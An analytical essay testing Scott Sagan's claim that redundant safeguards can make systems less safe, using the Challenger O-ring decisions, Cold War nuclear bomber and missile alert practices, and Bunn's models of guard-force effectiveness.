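In the passage that Farnam Street reprints, Sagan writes that the two O-rings "were listed as redundant safety components". They had been listed that way earlier, but no longer were at the time of the launch.

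NASA kept a list of parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. It put a part in Criticality 1 if there was no backup, and in Criticality 1R if there was one. On 24 November 1980 it classed the booster joint as 1R, though it acknowledged in the same entry that nobody could verify the secondary seal once the pressure in the motor passed about 40 per cent of its expected maximum. When the Commission's investigators showed this wording to Aldrich, he said he would have called the joint Criticality 1.

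Engineers at Marshall had warned since 1977 that joint rotation could disable the secondary seal. After further tests in May 1982, their managers accepted that the seal no longer worked once the joint had rotated, and on 17 December 1982 they moved the joint to Criticality 1. The shuttle programme required most systems to be able to survive a failure, so the joint now needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, a senior NASA official, signed it on 28 March 1983, less than a week before the sixth shuttle flight. Aldrich and another official said the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but Weeks denied this.

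Many of the people involved still thought of the joint as redundant. Glynn Lunney, who managed the shuttle programme at the time of the waiver, told the Commission that he had assumed both seals would work most of the time. Mulloy, Hardy and a third Marshall manager believed that the secondary seal would fail only with the worst possible combination of part dimensions. Howard McIntosh, the Thiokol engineer who wrote the case for flying with a single seal, said he had thought the joint had already been returned to 1R. Some documents on O-ring damage still used the old classification long after the change.

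The belief also affected launch decisions. In February 1985, after gas had got past a primary ring on the cold flight, the programme's highest-level review accepted the risk because of "limited exposure and redundancy". The Commission concluded that both Thiokol and Marshall kept relying on the secondary ring long after NASA declared that it was not a dependable backup.

This is the best evidence for Sagan's reading, because the February review took place almost a year before the accident and nobody there could have been inventing an excuse for it. But Vaughan's theory may explain why the belief survived. Managers who had learned to treat burnt rings as normal could also have learned to disregard a change of classification that had never stopped a flight.

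They had also seen the backup work. When the primary ring in the nozzle joint failed in April 1985, the secondary ring lost some rubber but held. But Boisjoly took this as a warning. He wrote to Lund in July that if the same thing happened in a joint between segments, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, because the secondary ring there couldn't keep up with the gap as it opened.

Sagan is less accurate about what the managers had been told. He writes that they failed to consider that cold might make both rings less resilient, because nobody had seen this happen in the numerous tests. But Thiokol had run its 1985 tests on cold rubber partly to see how well the secondary ring could back up the primary, and it had reported the results to Marshall that August. The managers did misjudge how independent the two seals were, but they did so after Boisjoly, an engineer, had warned them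 during the teleconference about the danger to the secondary.

### Did the backup cause the decision?

Sagan's argument depends heavily on the order of events. Thiokol's managers opposed the launch, then changed their minds after a Marshall official reminded them of the secondary ring. Sagan also quotes a Thiokol manager who recalled that they had spent all their time on whether the primary ring would seal, and that when they asked what would happen if it didn't, the answer was that the secondary would. A Marshall official, whom he also quotes, said that they had trusted the tests on the primary and, in the worst case, "had faith in the secondary". The page numbers Sagan gives for both statements seem to refer to Vaughan's book. If so, she had the same evidence and didn't think it explained the launch.

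Several other things that happened between the first recommendation and the second could have helped to change the managers' minds. Hardy said he was appalled, Mulloy gave his own interpretation of the data, and Mason told Lund to think like a manager. The managers also discussed a test in which an O-ring still sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of it. According to Mason, the test had not come across clearly earlier in the evening.

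At Marshall, the order of events counts against Sagan's argument. Mulloy and Hardy rejected Thiokol's advice as soon as they heard it, and cited the secondary ring as one of their arguments. Their earlier statements suggest they may have sincerely believed in the backup, but they favoured launching without being reminded of it.

Mulloy's main argument is hard to classify. He said NASA had been flying since 1982 on the understanding that one working seal was enough, and that the joint would still have one. If he meant the primary seal, he was not relying on a backup. But he also testified that, on Thiokol's analysis, the cold might disable the primary and leave NASA relying on the secondary. In that case he was prepared to launch already relying on the backup, like the machine operators in Norman's example who run past the first limit because there is a second. In 1982, NASA had accepted flying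 with one working seal on the assumption that it would be the primary.

An earlier episode partly tests whether managers accepted flying because they trusted the secondary ring. If they did, damage to a secondary ring should have made them more cautious, and at first it did. When Mulloy learned in mid-1985 that gas had burned the secondary ring in the nozzle joint, he imposed a launch constraint, which required NASA to deal with the problem before each flight. He had not done this for damage to primary rings. But he then waived the constraint for six flights in a row before *Challenger*'s, reasoning that a stronger leak test would now guarantee that the primary ring could seal. When one reason for flying failed, he accepted another, as one would expect if he was strongly inclined to keep flying anyway.

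Mulloy was also willing to accept cold where there was no backup. While Thiokol's managers talked privately, McDonald argued that the motor was supposed to be qualified only between 40°F and 90°F. According to McDonald's testimony, Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F, and that other parts could be colder.

We could better separate Sagan's explanation from the others if we knew what the same managers would have done had the joint had only one O-ring. The closest substitute would be their decisions about other cold-sensitive parts that had no backup. A recording of Thiokol's private discussion would also help, but the line was on mute, and the participants described the discussion only after the accident, when it was easier to admit to misplaced trust in a backup than to fear of losing a customer.

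The two reasons that Thiokol's managers agreed on give some support to Sagan's argument. The test with the cut O-ring suggested that a primary ring could seal even if it was slow and lost some rubber. But the engineers' worst fear was a ring so stiff that it never sealed, and the test gave no reassurance about that. The managers' only answer to that case was the secondary ring. With a single O-ring in the joint, they would have had no answer, though they might still have recommended the launch, because the engineers could not have proved that the primary would fail.

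## Did safety devices lead nuclear commanders to accept riskier practices?

Nuclear commanders were under pressure to be ready, much as the shuttle's managers were under pressure to launch. Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes a passage from *The Limits of Safety* in which Sagan sets out what American governments asked of these commanders. They had to be able to destroy a huge range of Soviet targets at any moment, even after a nuclear attack on their own country. They also had to ensure that no weapon ever went off by accident or without authority. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma. Sagan thinks nobody could have met both demands fully, and that the commands did better than anyone should have expected.

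The demands conflict because much of what makes a weapon quick to use also makes it easier to set off by mistake. Engineers at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, said so in a 1959 study described in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). They called nuclear safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages" and thought they had to give up some of it to make the weapons useful.

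A country's alert posture is how ready it keeps its nuclear forces. Overcompensation here would mean that commanders or presidents accepted a more dangerous posture because they trusted a safety device. But fear of a surprise attack could lead them to accept the same posture without any such device, so showing overcompensation requires evidence that trust in the device affected their decision.

### Flying complete bombs

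Early American bombs had a removable capsule of fissile material, which crews kept apart from the high explosives until they armed the weapon. With the capsule out, a crash could set off the explosives but not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s, the laboratories began to replace these bombs with sealed-pit weapons, which kept the fissile material permanently inside.

The new weapons relied on other protections. Their designers meant them to be "one-point safe", meaning that a fire or impact that set off the high explosives at a single point would not cause a nuclear explosion. Switches, pins and a lock on the bomb rack were supposed to stop anyone from arming or dropping a bomb by accident.

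In late August 1958, two Air Force colonels asked President Eisenhower to let the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bomber force, fly these weapons. Their *Briefing for the President on SAC Operations with Sealed-Pit Weapons* (1958) proposed unannounced test launches of bombers from ground alert and an airborne alert that would keep nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times. At first, a B-52 carrying two bombs would leave Loring Air Force Base in Maine every six hours on a 20-hour flight. Three aircraft would always be in the air with enough fuel to reach Soviet targets.

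The colonels argued to Eisenhower that the flights would improve SAC's ability to deter an attack and retaliate. They also said that the "substantial hazards" of flying the older type of weapon had prevented flights with complete, war-ready weapons until then, but that crews could fly the sealed-pit weapons "within acceptable safety tolerances". They asked for about 1,000 flights in the first year.

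This is strong evidence of overcompensation as Sagan defines it. Officers who wanted permission to fly the new bombs fully assembled, a riskier practice, gave the bombs' safer design as a reason to allow it. The organisation also approved, in a single decision, a type of operation it had previously avoided.

However, the sealed-pit design also removed SAC's surest safeguard, which was to keep the fissile material separate from the rest of the bomb. R. N. Brodie, who wrote a history of weapons safety at Sandia in the 1980s, thought the older practice had achieved safety in a "visible and almost absolute manner". The colonels admitted that they couldn't rule out an accidental nuclear explosion with the new weapons, although they said the probability "approaches zero". Flying a sealed-pit bomb was much safer than flying an old bomb fully assembled, but probably less safe than flying an old bomb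 with its capsule out.

Eisenhower's advisers did discuss the danger. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for developing the weapons, warned that even without a nuclear explosion, the high explosives in a bomb could scatter plutonium. He wanted the aircraft to take off only from Loring. One of the colonels replied that decontamination would not be difficult. Eisenhower asked whether SAC could run the exercise without weapons on board, and was told that it did so all the time. He was generally in favour, subject to a check with the State Department, and he approved the airborne flights in September.

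In the record of that meeting, nobody questions the claim that an accidental nuclear explosion was almost impossible. Earlier that year, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had called the risk a "negligible factor" because of the weapons' safety controls.

### Fear of a surprise attack

The main rival explanation is that SAC wanted bombers in the air because Soviet forces might destroy them on the ground. *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland* (Kristensen, 2004) gives this as the official justification for the flights. The Gaither Panel, a government advisory group, had raised similar concerns. Eisenhower told the Defense Department in early 1958 to report on ways to make SAC less vulnerable to a surprise bomber attack, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*. The U.S. Air Force's *Vulnerability of SAC Bombers in Early 1960's* (1959) lists ground alert and dispersal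 as ways to help bombers survive, and adds that the Air Force was testing an airborne alert.

Strategic Air Command (SAC) had also raised its readiness before anyone argued to Eisenhower that sealed-pit weapons were safe. According to a SAC letter, its ground alert began on 1 October 1957 with 129 bombers and 138 weapons.

Fear clearly explains why SAC wanted an airborne alert, but it doesn't fully explain why SAC waited until 1958 to fly complete weapons. In 1957 SAC was already worried enough to keep loaded bombers ready on the ground, but on the colonels' account it kept fully assembled weapons out of the air because of the danger of an accident. SAC began flying them when officers believed they had a safer bomb.

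The timing isn't conclusive, because the new bombs were also light for their explosive power and always ready for use, which gave SAC military reasons to start the flights when they arrived. The colonels may also have raised safety only because they expected the President to ask about it. In that case, trust in the bombs' safety was not SAC's motive, but it could still have mattered if Eisenhower would have refused the flights without the assurance.

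In March 1958, General Thomas White, the Air Force chief of staff, considered how to respond if radar gave an uncertain warning of a missile attack. He wrote in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* that he would not want to launch missiles on such a warning, because nobody could recall them. Bombers could turn back if the alarm was false, under a procedure called "Fail Safe". White wrote that launching them would be "most appropriate", and would put part of the force in the air "without the slightest risk should the alert prove to be false". He had already instructed SAC to launch its alert bombers automatically in a defence emergency.

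White considered the same threat with and without a recall procedure, and accepted a launch on uncertain warning only with one. There is no such comparison for *Challenger*, because nobody knows what the managers would have done about a joint with one O-ring. A longer extract from the U.S. Air Force memorandum shows that White was also afraid of how little time fast missiles would leave for a decision, but the recall procedure made him willing to act on that fear before he knew whether the attack was real.

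White also overrated the safeguard. Armed bombers can crash on the way out or back, and the Soviet Union might have mistaken a mass take-off for the start of an attack. The memorandum is weaker evidence about what White would have done, because he was comparing the bombers with a future missile force. As head of the Air Force, he also had an interest in showing what bombers could do that missiles couldn't.

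### Goldsboro

The airborne alert began well. In November 1958, the first full month after SAC's October flights, 113 armed bombers took off. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *SAC Maneuver of Sealed-Pit Weapons*, a progress report for the President, lists "No accidents or incidents". The colonels had told Eisenhower that experience from the first flights would inform how far to expand the alert. According to Kristensen, in the following years SAC at times kept as many as twelve nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock.

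In January 1961, a B-52 carrying two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. This was the first serious test of the colonels' safety argument. They had used the same type of bomb to show Eisenhower how safe the new weapons were, and had said that one could explode by accident only if a series of errors or failures happened on the same flight.

At Goldsboro, a single event caused several safeguards to fail. As the aircraft came apart, it released both bombs and pulled out safety pins that a crew member would normally have had to remove. One bomb then went through most of its arming sequence as it fell by parachute. It didn't explode because one switch was still set to "safe". On the other bomb, the impact turned the same kind of switch to "armed", but also damaged the contacts it needed to work. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, later said the country had avoided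 a nuclear explosion "by the slightest margin of chance".

Goldsboro was therefore a common-mode failure. It weakens the assurance Eisenhower received, because the colonels had treated a chain of failures as nearly impossible without allowing for a single accident that could cause many of them together. Managers make the same kind of mistake when they multiply the miss rates of two similar checks. Sandia's engineers were more careful by October 1961, when they wrote that designers should never assume the chance of equipment malfunctions is negligible.

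Commanders who trusted safety controls did not always use them as designed. In February 1959, General Thomas Power, the head of SAC, called an accidental explosion "extremely remote", partly because of the controls on his bombers. In the same letter, he complained that some of these controls were awkward to operate, including the lanyards, the cords that pulled out the safety pins. He wanted a better balance between safety and quick reaction. At Goldsboro, the lanyards helped to start the arming sequence, so the bombs might have been safer if SAC had stopped using lanyards, as Power suggested.

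### The bomber over Thule

SAC also kept one of its armed bombers, a B-52, circling above the radar station at Thule, in north-west Greenland, so that the crew could see whether the base was still there. The station was supposed to warn of Soviet missiles, but if it stopped transmitting, headquarters would not know whether the connection had failed or an attack had begun. Sagan writes in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the book of his debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, that air defence commanders put sensors at the base to report a nuclear explosion, but SAC wanted its own source of information as well.

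These aircraft came from the airborne alert force, so they carried hydrogen bombs. If one had crashed onto the station and exploded, the radar would have gone silent while the sensors indicated a nuclear explosion. A backup meant to check the station would have destroyed it and produced false evidence of an attack. Sagan writes that nobody at SAC headquarters or the Pentagon imagined this.

On 21 January 1968, the bomber on this mission caught fire and crashed with four bombs aboard. Geoff Forden, an analyst who studied nuclear programmes, discusses the crash in a 2009 commentary with the same title as Sagan's article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. He puts the crash about seven miles from the base and uses it as an example of a backup that was not independent of what it protected.

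That makes Thule another common-mode failure. It would be overcompensation if SAC had used the bomber to justify something riskier, such as acting on less certain warnings, but Sagan doesn't claim this. Trust in the bombs' safety may also have contributed, because people who thought an accidental explosion practically impossible would see little reason not to fly armed aircraft over their own radar. But Sagan attributes the decision to a failure to imagine the accident, not to a judgement that the bombs were safe enough.

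Neither the Thule crash nor the bomber crash at Palomares, Spain, two years earlier caused a nuclear explosion, so in that respect the sealed-pit weapons seem to have worked as intended. But both accidents spread plutonium, as McCone had warned. The new design was worse than the old one for this hazard, because a plutonium capsule stored elsewhere would not have been in the wreckage. The colonel's assurance about decontamination was too optimistic. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome*, more than 1,600 Air Force personnel worked on the clean-up at Palomares.

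Somebody had written on the 1958 briefing that only a tenth of SAC's weapons would contain any plutonium by mid-1959, and that these would be Mark 28s. The bomber that crashed at Thule was carrying four Mark 28s.

The day after the crash, SAC ordered crews to take the nuclear weapons off its airborne alert aircraft. Sagan says civilian leaders cancelled the programme after a series of crashes. The Soviet threat had not suddenly shrunk, so the decision suggests that beliefs about safety could affect alert posture independently of fear of the Soviet Union. But airborne bombers had also become less important. By May 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos, according to *Wing I and 564 SMS Malmstrom AFB, MT, Chronology 1959-2014* (2016). These were much harder to destroy in a surprise attack than aircraft parked at a base.

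SAC stayed ready after it gave up the armed flights. It still planned to fly armed bombers over Thule in a future crisis, and a Strategic Air Command (1991) history dates the end of its bomber alert to September 1991.

Officials were also slow to act on new doubts about weapon safety. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's engineers found that they couldn't predict how some weapons would behave in a severe accident, or even show how unsafe they were. They listed four types that needed urgent attention, including the B28, the type involved in the Thule accident. According to Brodie, senior officials decided that since no weapon had exploded accidentally, they could do more studies and make improvements gradually.

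Readiness sometimes fell when doubts became public. The National Security Archive (2022) describes how officials in the 1980s avoided questions about a short-range missile that bombers carried on alert. After Congress and the *Washington Post* took up the matter, Defense Secretary Richard Cheney banned crews from loading the missile in peacetime in 1990. The Cold War was ending, so this may have been an unusually easy concession.

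### The missiles at Malmstrom

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Strategic Air Command (SAC) was in a hurry to use an unfinished weapon, the Minuteman missile. Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana was about to receive the first operational ones. *Building Malmstrom's Minuteman Missile Fields in Central Montana, 1960-1963* (Hallsell, 2021) describes how a crew of two in an underground control centre was meant to watch over ten missiles and wait for orders to launch.

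Power told the local commander, Colonel Burton Andrus, to find a way to launch the first ten missiles. *Missile Crisis spurs untested ICBM usage* (Hallsell, 2022) reports that Andrus's unit had accepted the missiles before Boeing's technicians finished testing them, and that nobody was entirely sure they would work. Airmen had to "kluge the system". They gave the first missile an "emergency launch capability" from one control centre, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Malmstrom remembers Cuban missile crisis*. The Malmstrom chronology describes the result as closer to emergency combat status than to a true alert. SAC did not declare the missiles operational until 11 December.

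In Sagan's more alarming account, officers rigged the missiles so that they could launch them immediately and on their own, a serious violation of the Minuteman safety rules. When investigators looked into this after the crisis, someone altered the evidence to hide it from higher authorities.

The safeguards here were the normal launch controls, and the riskier practice was putting missiles on alert without them. The officers removed the controls because the controls were in the way, much as Norman's workers prop open locked doors. According to an account by Air Force Global Strike Command, SAC issued special orders during the crisis to bypass certain safety regulations and make missiles usable. Fear of war is enough to explain this without overcompensation, and there is no sign that anyone accepted the riskier practice because they trusted the controls.

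No document shows that Power treated his crews as the trusted safeguard, accepting missing controls because he trusted the crews to behave responsibly. Andrus did express confidence in his airmen, but in their ability to get around any safeguard. He thought nobody had yet built a weapon system that "professional Airmen could not outsmart".

Malmstrom is still relevant to the argument because leaders who approve an alert posture in peacetime usually assume its safeguards will stay in place. The colonels had told Eisenhower that any approval would depend on keeping the safety controls they described, or similar ones. The Union of Concerned Scientists warns that safety measures are more likely to erode under the time pressure and confusion of a crisis. Commanders also raise readiness in a crisis, so there may be more hazards at the same time as each is more likely to get past the safeguards.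 The altered evidence made this problem harder to correct because officials can't learn from a near miss they never hear about.

### Permissive action links

A permissive action link is a coded lock meant to stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the code. If these locks led to overcompensation, we would expect governments to have spread weapons more widely, or kept them at higher readiness, because the weapons had locks.

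Coded locks on American nuclear weapons overseas were, at least originally, a response to a risk that the government had already taken by dispersing the weapons more widely. In March 1958 George Vest, a State Department official at the US European Command, warned that accidents would increase as Western Europe "becomes saturated with nuclear stockpiles". Sandia's engineers recommended the locks in October 1961, partly because so many weapons were abroad and on high alert. Allied troops were also about to learn how to use some of them. William Stevens, who helped to write the recommendation and later wrote a history of Sandia's safety work, says that engineers developed the locks to prevent the unauthorised use of weapons overseas.

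The locks could still have affected later deployment decisions. A president considering bringing weapons home might have left them in Europe once they had locks, or agreed to send more. A decision paper that made further deployments conditional on the locks would be good evidence of this. The record of the sealed-pit weapons contains something similar, but Stevens's history of the locks is more about military resistance to such controls.

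Sagan notes the same resistance in his review of Schlosser's *Command and Control* in *The American Scholar*. Sandia's engineers persuaded the Pentagon to adopt new safety devices, often over the objections of Air Force officials who feared a loss of readiness. The engineers proposed "goofproofers", devices that would finish arming a missile's warhead only in flight. Air Force officers replied that they had no personnel who would goof off. The Navy let ship commanders hold a removable part that a nuclear weapon needed to work, but Stevens says this was "intolerable" for submarine missiles because it would make them less ready.

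The best-known story about such resistance concerns the Minuteman missiles. McNamara had coded locks put on them, and SAC is said to have set every code to eight zeros so that the locks could not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied it. In Reason's *Defense*, a former officer who commanded a Minuteman crew from 1966 to 1970 says more generally that safety in those years depended mainly on the crews rather than on mechanical devices.

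Officers who see a lock as an obstacle are unlikely to take more risks because of it. Civilian leaders are more likely to have overcompensated, because they wanted the locks and might have believed the locks had solved the problem. If the story about the zeros is true, McNamara was relying on a safeguard that his own commanders had disabled. That would show false confidence, but it would be overcompensation only if he had also agreed to keep the missiles readier to launch, or to deploy more of them, because he trusted the locks.

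A case from the 1980s comes closer. The Army planned launch exercises for its Pershing II missile in which a computer would run the countdown to one second before take-off. Stevens thought this made an unauthorised launch possible and formally objected. An Army captain, John Wagner, then proposed a device in the missile's first stage that would need a coded signal to work. If the Army kept the exercises because of this device, a safeguard made a risky practice acceptable, though the Army had planned the exercises without it. The device may also have made the exercises safe enough, in which case nobody overcompensated by mistake.

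### From Minot to Barksdale

In his 2013 review, Sagan used the flight from Minot to Barksdale to illustrate false confidence. The flight began with social shirking by the people who should have checked the six nuclear missiles.

After the missiles were loaded by mistake, the bomber stood on the runways at the two bases for more than 24 hours in total without the special guards who normally protect nuclear weapons. Sagan adds that the pilots didn't know what they were carrying, so they would not have followed the right emergency procedures in the air, such as jettisoning the missiles if necessary. The incident eventually led to a major shake-up of the Air Force's leadership.

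Since nobody involved knew about these dangers, this would be overcompensation only if someone had earlier decided to take a greater risk because of the checks. Commanders might, for example, have let crews handle nuclear and conventional missiles together because they trusted later inspections to tell them apart. Sagan's review identifies no such decision. His phrase "false sense of confidence" fits both mechanisms, so readers could easily mistake Minot for evidence of overcompensation.

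### Advice for new nuclear states

In his debate with Waltz, Sagan applied the overcompensation argument to nuclear weapons. He considered whether the United States should help new nuclear states protect their arsenals, for instance by sharing information about safer weapon designs or secure storage. He thought this would help if the technology improved only safety and security, not the weapons' readiness for use. But he wrote that a broad policy of this kind could be "highly counterproductive" if it led these states to think that "they could safely operate large nuclear arsenals on high states of alert".

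Sagan wrote this as a warning about what might happen. He preferred that new nuclear states keep small arsenals under civilian control, with the parts of each weapon separated and stored away from the missiles or aircraft. He also wanted the United States and Russia to move closer to this arrangement.

His distinction between technology that improves safety and technology that raises readiness is hard to apply. Suppose a government keeps its warheads in pieces because it fears that a rebellious officer might use one. If a foreign adviser gives it coded locks, which have no military use of their own, the government may feel able to assemble the warheads and mount them on missiles. The locks would have made higher readiness acceptable, much as one-point safety made it acceptable to fly complete bombs. The overall risk could rise even if the locks worked, because keeping the warheads in pieces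 had been a strong protection.

Waltz expected new nuclear states to take good care of their weapons because they had "every incentive" to avoid accidents, which could bring retaliation. In his view, a government that raised its readiness after getting better locks would probably have weighed the danger sensibly. Sagan replied that governments do not act like a single rational person. Military organisations have their own interests, and officers who value readiness may not suffer the full consequences of an accident.

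Waltz and Sagan also disagreed about how far new nuclear states would follow the American pattern. Waltz pointed out that every nuclear country had managed to control its early, crude forces. Sagan answered that many newer ones share a border with their main rival, so they have very little time to check a warning. The short warning time gives him a reason to expect more accidents, but it also strengthens the rival explanation for high readiness, because a government that might have only minutes to respond has a reason to keep its weapons ready whether or not they have good locks.

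India and Pakistan are the obvious places to test Sagan's warning. Forden discussed American help for Pakistan in his 2009 commentary, after the journalist Seymour Hersh had reported far-reaching cooperation between the United States and Pakistan on nuclear security. Forden doubted much of the report but considered what might follow if it were true. Pakistan might hide some weapons from the Americans in a second, secret arsenal. Its bases would then need a procedure for admitting unfamiliar teams with nuclear weapons, and extremists could pose as such a team. If American troops were allowed to remove weapons in an emergency, terrorists could pose as those troops.

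Forden worried that help could create new ways for security to fail, while Sagan worried that it could make Pakistan bolder. These concerns lead to different advice. Forden thought the safest help was money for physical security and consultation on other dangers, but this kind of help could also make a government overconfident.

Since then, India at least seems to have moved towards higher readiness. It long kept its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, but it now sends missile submarines on patrol and keeps some land-based missiles in sealed canisters, which suggests that some warheads are already in place. India had military reasons for these changes. Submarines and mobile missiles are harder to destroy in a first strike, and a submarine crew can't collect warheads from land during a crisis. To attribute the changes to overcompensation, one would need evidence like the 1958 briefing,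 such as a document in which Indian officials argued that better safeguards now allowed them to keep weapons assembled.

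## Does overcompensation by itself make a system less safe?

Historical documents sometimes show that officials took a greater risk because they trusted a safeguard, but they rarely show whether the added risk outweighed the protection. Several researchers took up that question in *Risk Analysis*, which published four short replies in the same issue as Sagan's 2004 article and longer responses in 2006 and 2008. They mostly discuss guards, because Sagan had written about guards at nuclear sites, but much of the discussion also applies to overcompensation.

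### Bunn's curves

Bunn, who worked on nuclear security at Harvard, objected that Sagan had no data on how strong the effect of shirking is. Sagan's warning relied on an assumed curve, and Bunn showed how much the result changes with a different curve.

Suppose each of *n* guards has a chance *e* of stopping an attack, and that one success is enough. The force as a whole then stops an attack with probability

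1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

In Sagan's model, each guard's effectiveness, *e*, starts at 75 per cent and falls by 15 points with each added guard. The force's overall effectiveness peaks at 84 per cent with two guards and drops to zero with six. Bunn also started at 75 per cent but multiplied *e* by 0.85 for each added guard. The force's effectiveness then peaks at nearly 92 per cent with five guards and declines slowly with more.

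He also tried two more optimistic rules. In one, each new guard multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.95. In the other, a lone guard is only 10 per cent effective, and each addition multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 1.2 up to ten guards and by 0.95 from then on. The formula gives these results for the whole force:

| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 | Improve, then decline |
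|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 15 | 0% | 70% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 30 | 0% | 18% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Bunn thought multiplication more plausible than subtraction because many sites employ large guard forces, so the people who run them evidently don't believe that guards become useless after the first handful. But this argument also counts against the 0.85 rule. Bunn wrote that the rule's curve never collapses. That is true up to 15 guards, where his graph ends, but under the rule a force of 30 would be much worse than a single guard. Sagan could also reply that the size of existing forces is weak evidence, since he thinks officials add guards partly to be seen doing something.

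Bunn gave two practical reasons why guards might be more effective in larger numbers. First, some guards at American nuclear power plants had told a watchdog group that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might stay and fight. Second, a larger force could cope better with a traitor. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the other four are in serious trouble, but a force of twenty would be barely weakened. Bunn also pointed out dangers that Sagan had not mentioned. A site that expands its force in a hurry may overwork its guards, skimp on background checks or hold down pay, and there was some evidence that American plants had done all three after 2001.

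Overcompensation has the same gap in evidence and depends on the same curves. Under the break-even condition, the more a safeguard reduces the chance of failure, the more activity must grow to cancel its benefit. A lone guard in these models misses 25 per cent of attacks. Adding an equally good and fully independent second guard would cut that to 6.25 per cent, so the site's exposure would have to quadruple to cancel the benefit. It would have to triple under Bunn's 0.95 rule, rise by 90 per cent under his 0.85 rule, and rise by 56 per cent under Sagan's rule. A third guard makes Sagan's force slightly worse, so there would be no benefit to cancel.

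To tell whether a site had passed any of these thresholds, we would also need to know how much managers expand when they get more guards. Bunn's complaint about the lack of data applies to this question as much as to shirking. The best defence of Sagan is that he was warning people not to assume that more guards mean more security. He can give that warning without measuring how managers respond, though he would need the measurement to show that a particular site had become less safe.

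### What mock attacks could measure

Bunn proposed getting the missing data from exercises. American nuclear sites already assessed their guards in two ways, one of which was computer modelling. The ASSESS program simulated battles between guards and terrorists, using records of real fights between small military units. It had no explicit way to represent shirking, so adding guards always helped in its simulations.

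The other was a mock attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security* describes how these tests improved. Before September 2001, each operating plant had one about every eight years, and referees decided who had shouted "Bang!" first. Afterwards, each plant had one about every three years, and both sides carried laser guns like those used in laser tag to settle who had shot whom.

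The testers could learn how well forces of different sizes fight by varying the number of guards and keeping the attackers the same, which would rule out some of Bunn's curves. They would learn less about shirking, because the guards know when they are being tested. A guard who dozes on an ordinary night, trusting a colleague to watch the fence, is likely to stay awake during the exercise. Bunn expected this problem, and he wanted teams independent of the guard force to design the tests, because guards were unlikely to take seriously the idea that they might shirk.

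The exercises could not measure overcompensation, because the people who might overcompensate don't take part. A plant manager might store more dangerous material on site or put off a repair because the guards seem strong, perhaps months after an exercise. Researchers would have to track what sites did after their guard forces grew, and compare that with what similar sites did when their forces stayed the same size. Sites for comparison were probably scarce in the United States after 2001, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered tighter security at commercial plants.

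Bunn also thought it misleading to rate guards by their effectiveness against an unspecified, unchanging threat, because a force that can beat three attackers might lose to ten. Regulators instead set a "design basis threat", the number and type of attackers that a site must be able to defeat. They set a larger one for weapons facilities than for power plants, since an attack on a weapons facility could do more harm. This matters more for overcompensation than Bunn indicated, because a site that takes on more dangerous work should then have to meet a tougher standard. That would discourage overcompensation as long as the regulator noticed the change and was willing to impose the cost. Bunn was not confident that regulators would be willing. He called the setting of the threat a political process, and reported that the threat adopted for power plants in 2003 was far smaller than the four teams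 of hijackers who had attacked on 11 September.

### Are guards redundant at all?

*Redundancy and nuclear security* (Apostolakis, 2004) objected that redundancy has little relevance to the security of nuclear sites. According to Ghaffarzadegan's summary of the reply, Apostolakis doubted that adding guards counts as redundancy, because one guard may not be able to do the job alone. If it takes ten guards to hold off a squad of terrorists, then ten guards make up a single safeguard with no backup.

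This is a good objection to the formula behind Sagan's and Bunn's curves, in which a single guard's success is enough. It is weaker for tasks that one person can do, such as noticing a hole in a fence or checking a pass. It also has little effect on the overcompensation argument, which requires only that managers think the site is safer and take more risk as a result. They could do that after hiring a tenth guard or building a thicker wall.

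But if any safety improvement can lead to overcompensation, it is hard to see why Sagan counts it as a problem with redundancy. Better brakes can have the same effect as a second set of brakes. The reason may be that redundancy is especially easy to overrate. A manager who multiplies two failure rates gets a tiny number and may never ask whether the failures are independent. Thickening a wall is less likely to lead to this mistake, because there is only one failure rate to estimate.

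Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, was closer to Sagan's view. According to Ghaffarzadegan's summary, he argued that the most important effect of redundancy is to make people feel safe, and distinguished the logic of designing a system from the logic of operating it. His example is an incident in which the design required two pilots to confirm the identity of two helicopters independently. The second pilot couldn't get a clear view and reported only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly, so neither check was reliable in operation.

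Most redundant machinery does more than make people feel safe. An airliner that loses one engine, for example, can usually land on the other. If redundancy only made people feel safe, as may be true of the helicopters, any extra activity it encouraged would add to the danger, with no benefit to offset it. People can also feel safe without changing what they do, so Carroll's point covers only one of the steps needed for overcompensation.

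Ted Yellman argued in 2006 that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. He drew on the service record of jet engines on large airliners, where engineers have long experience of both independent and related failures. He also recommended event-sequence analysis, which he thought usually handles related failures better than fault trees do. Fault trees, the more common method, are diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

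Jet engines are a fair test of Sagan's point about common-mode failure, but a much weaker test of his other two mechanisms, shirking and overcompensation, which depend on how people respond to redundancy. An airline with safer engines may decide to fly further from land, for example. An analyst could in principle include that decision in an event sequence, but estimating its probability would require knowing how airlines respond to safer engines, and the engines' failure record doesn't contain that information.

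### Ghaffarzadegan's simulation

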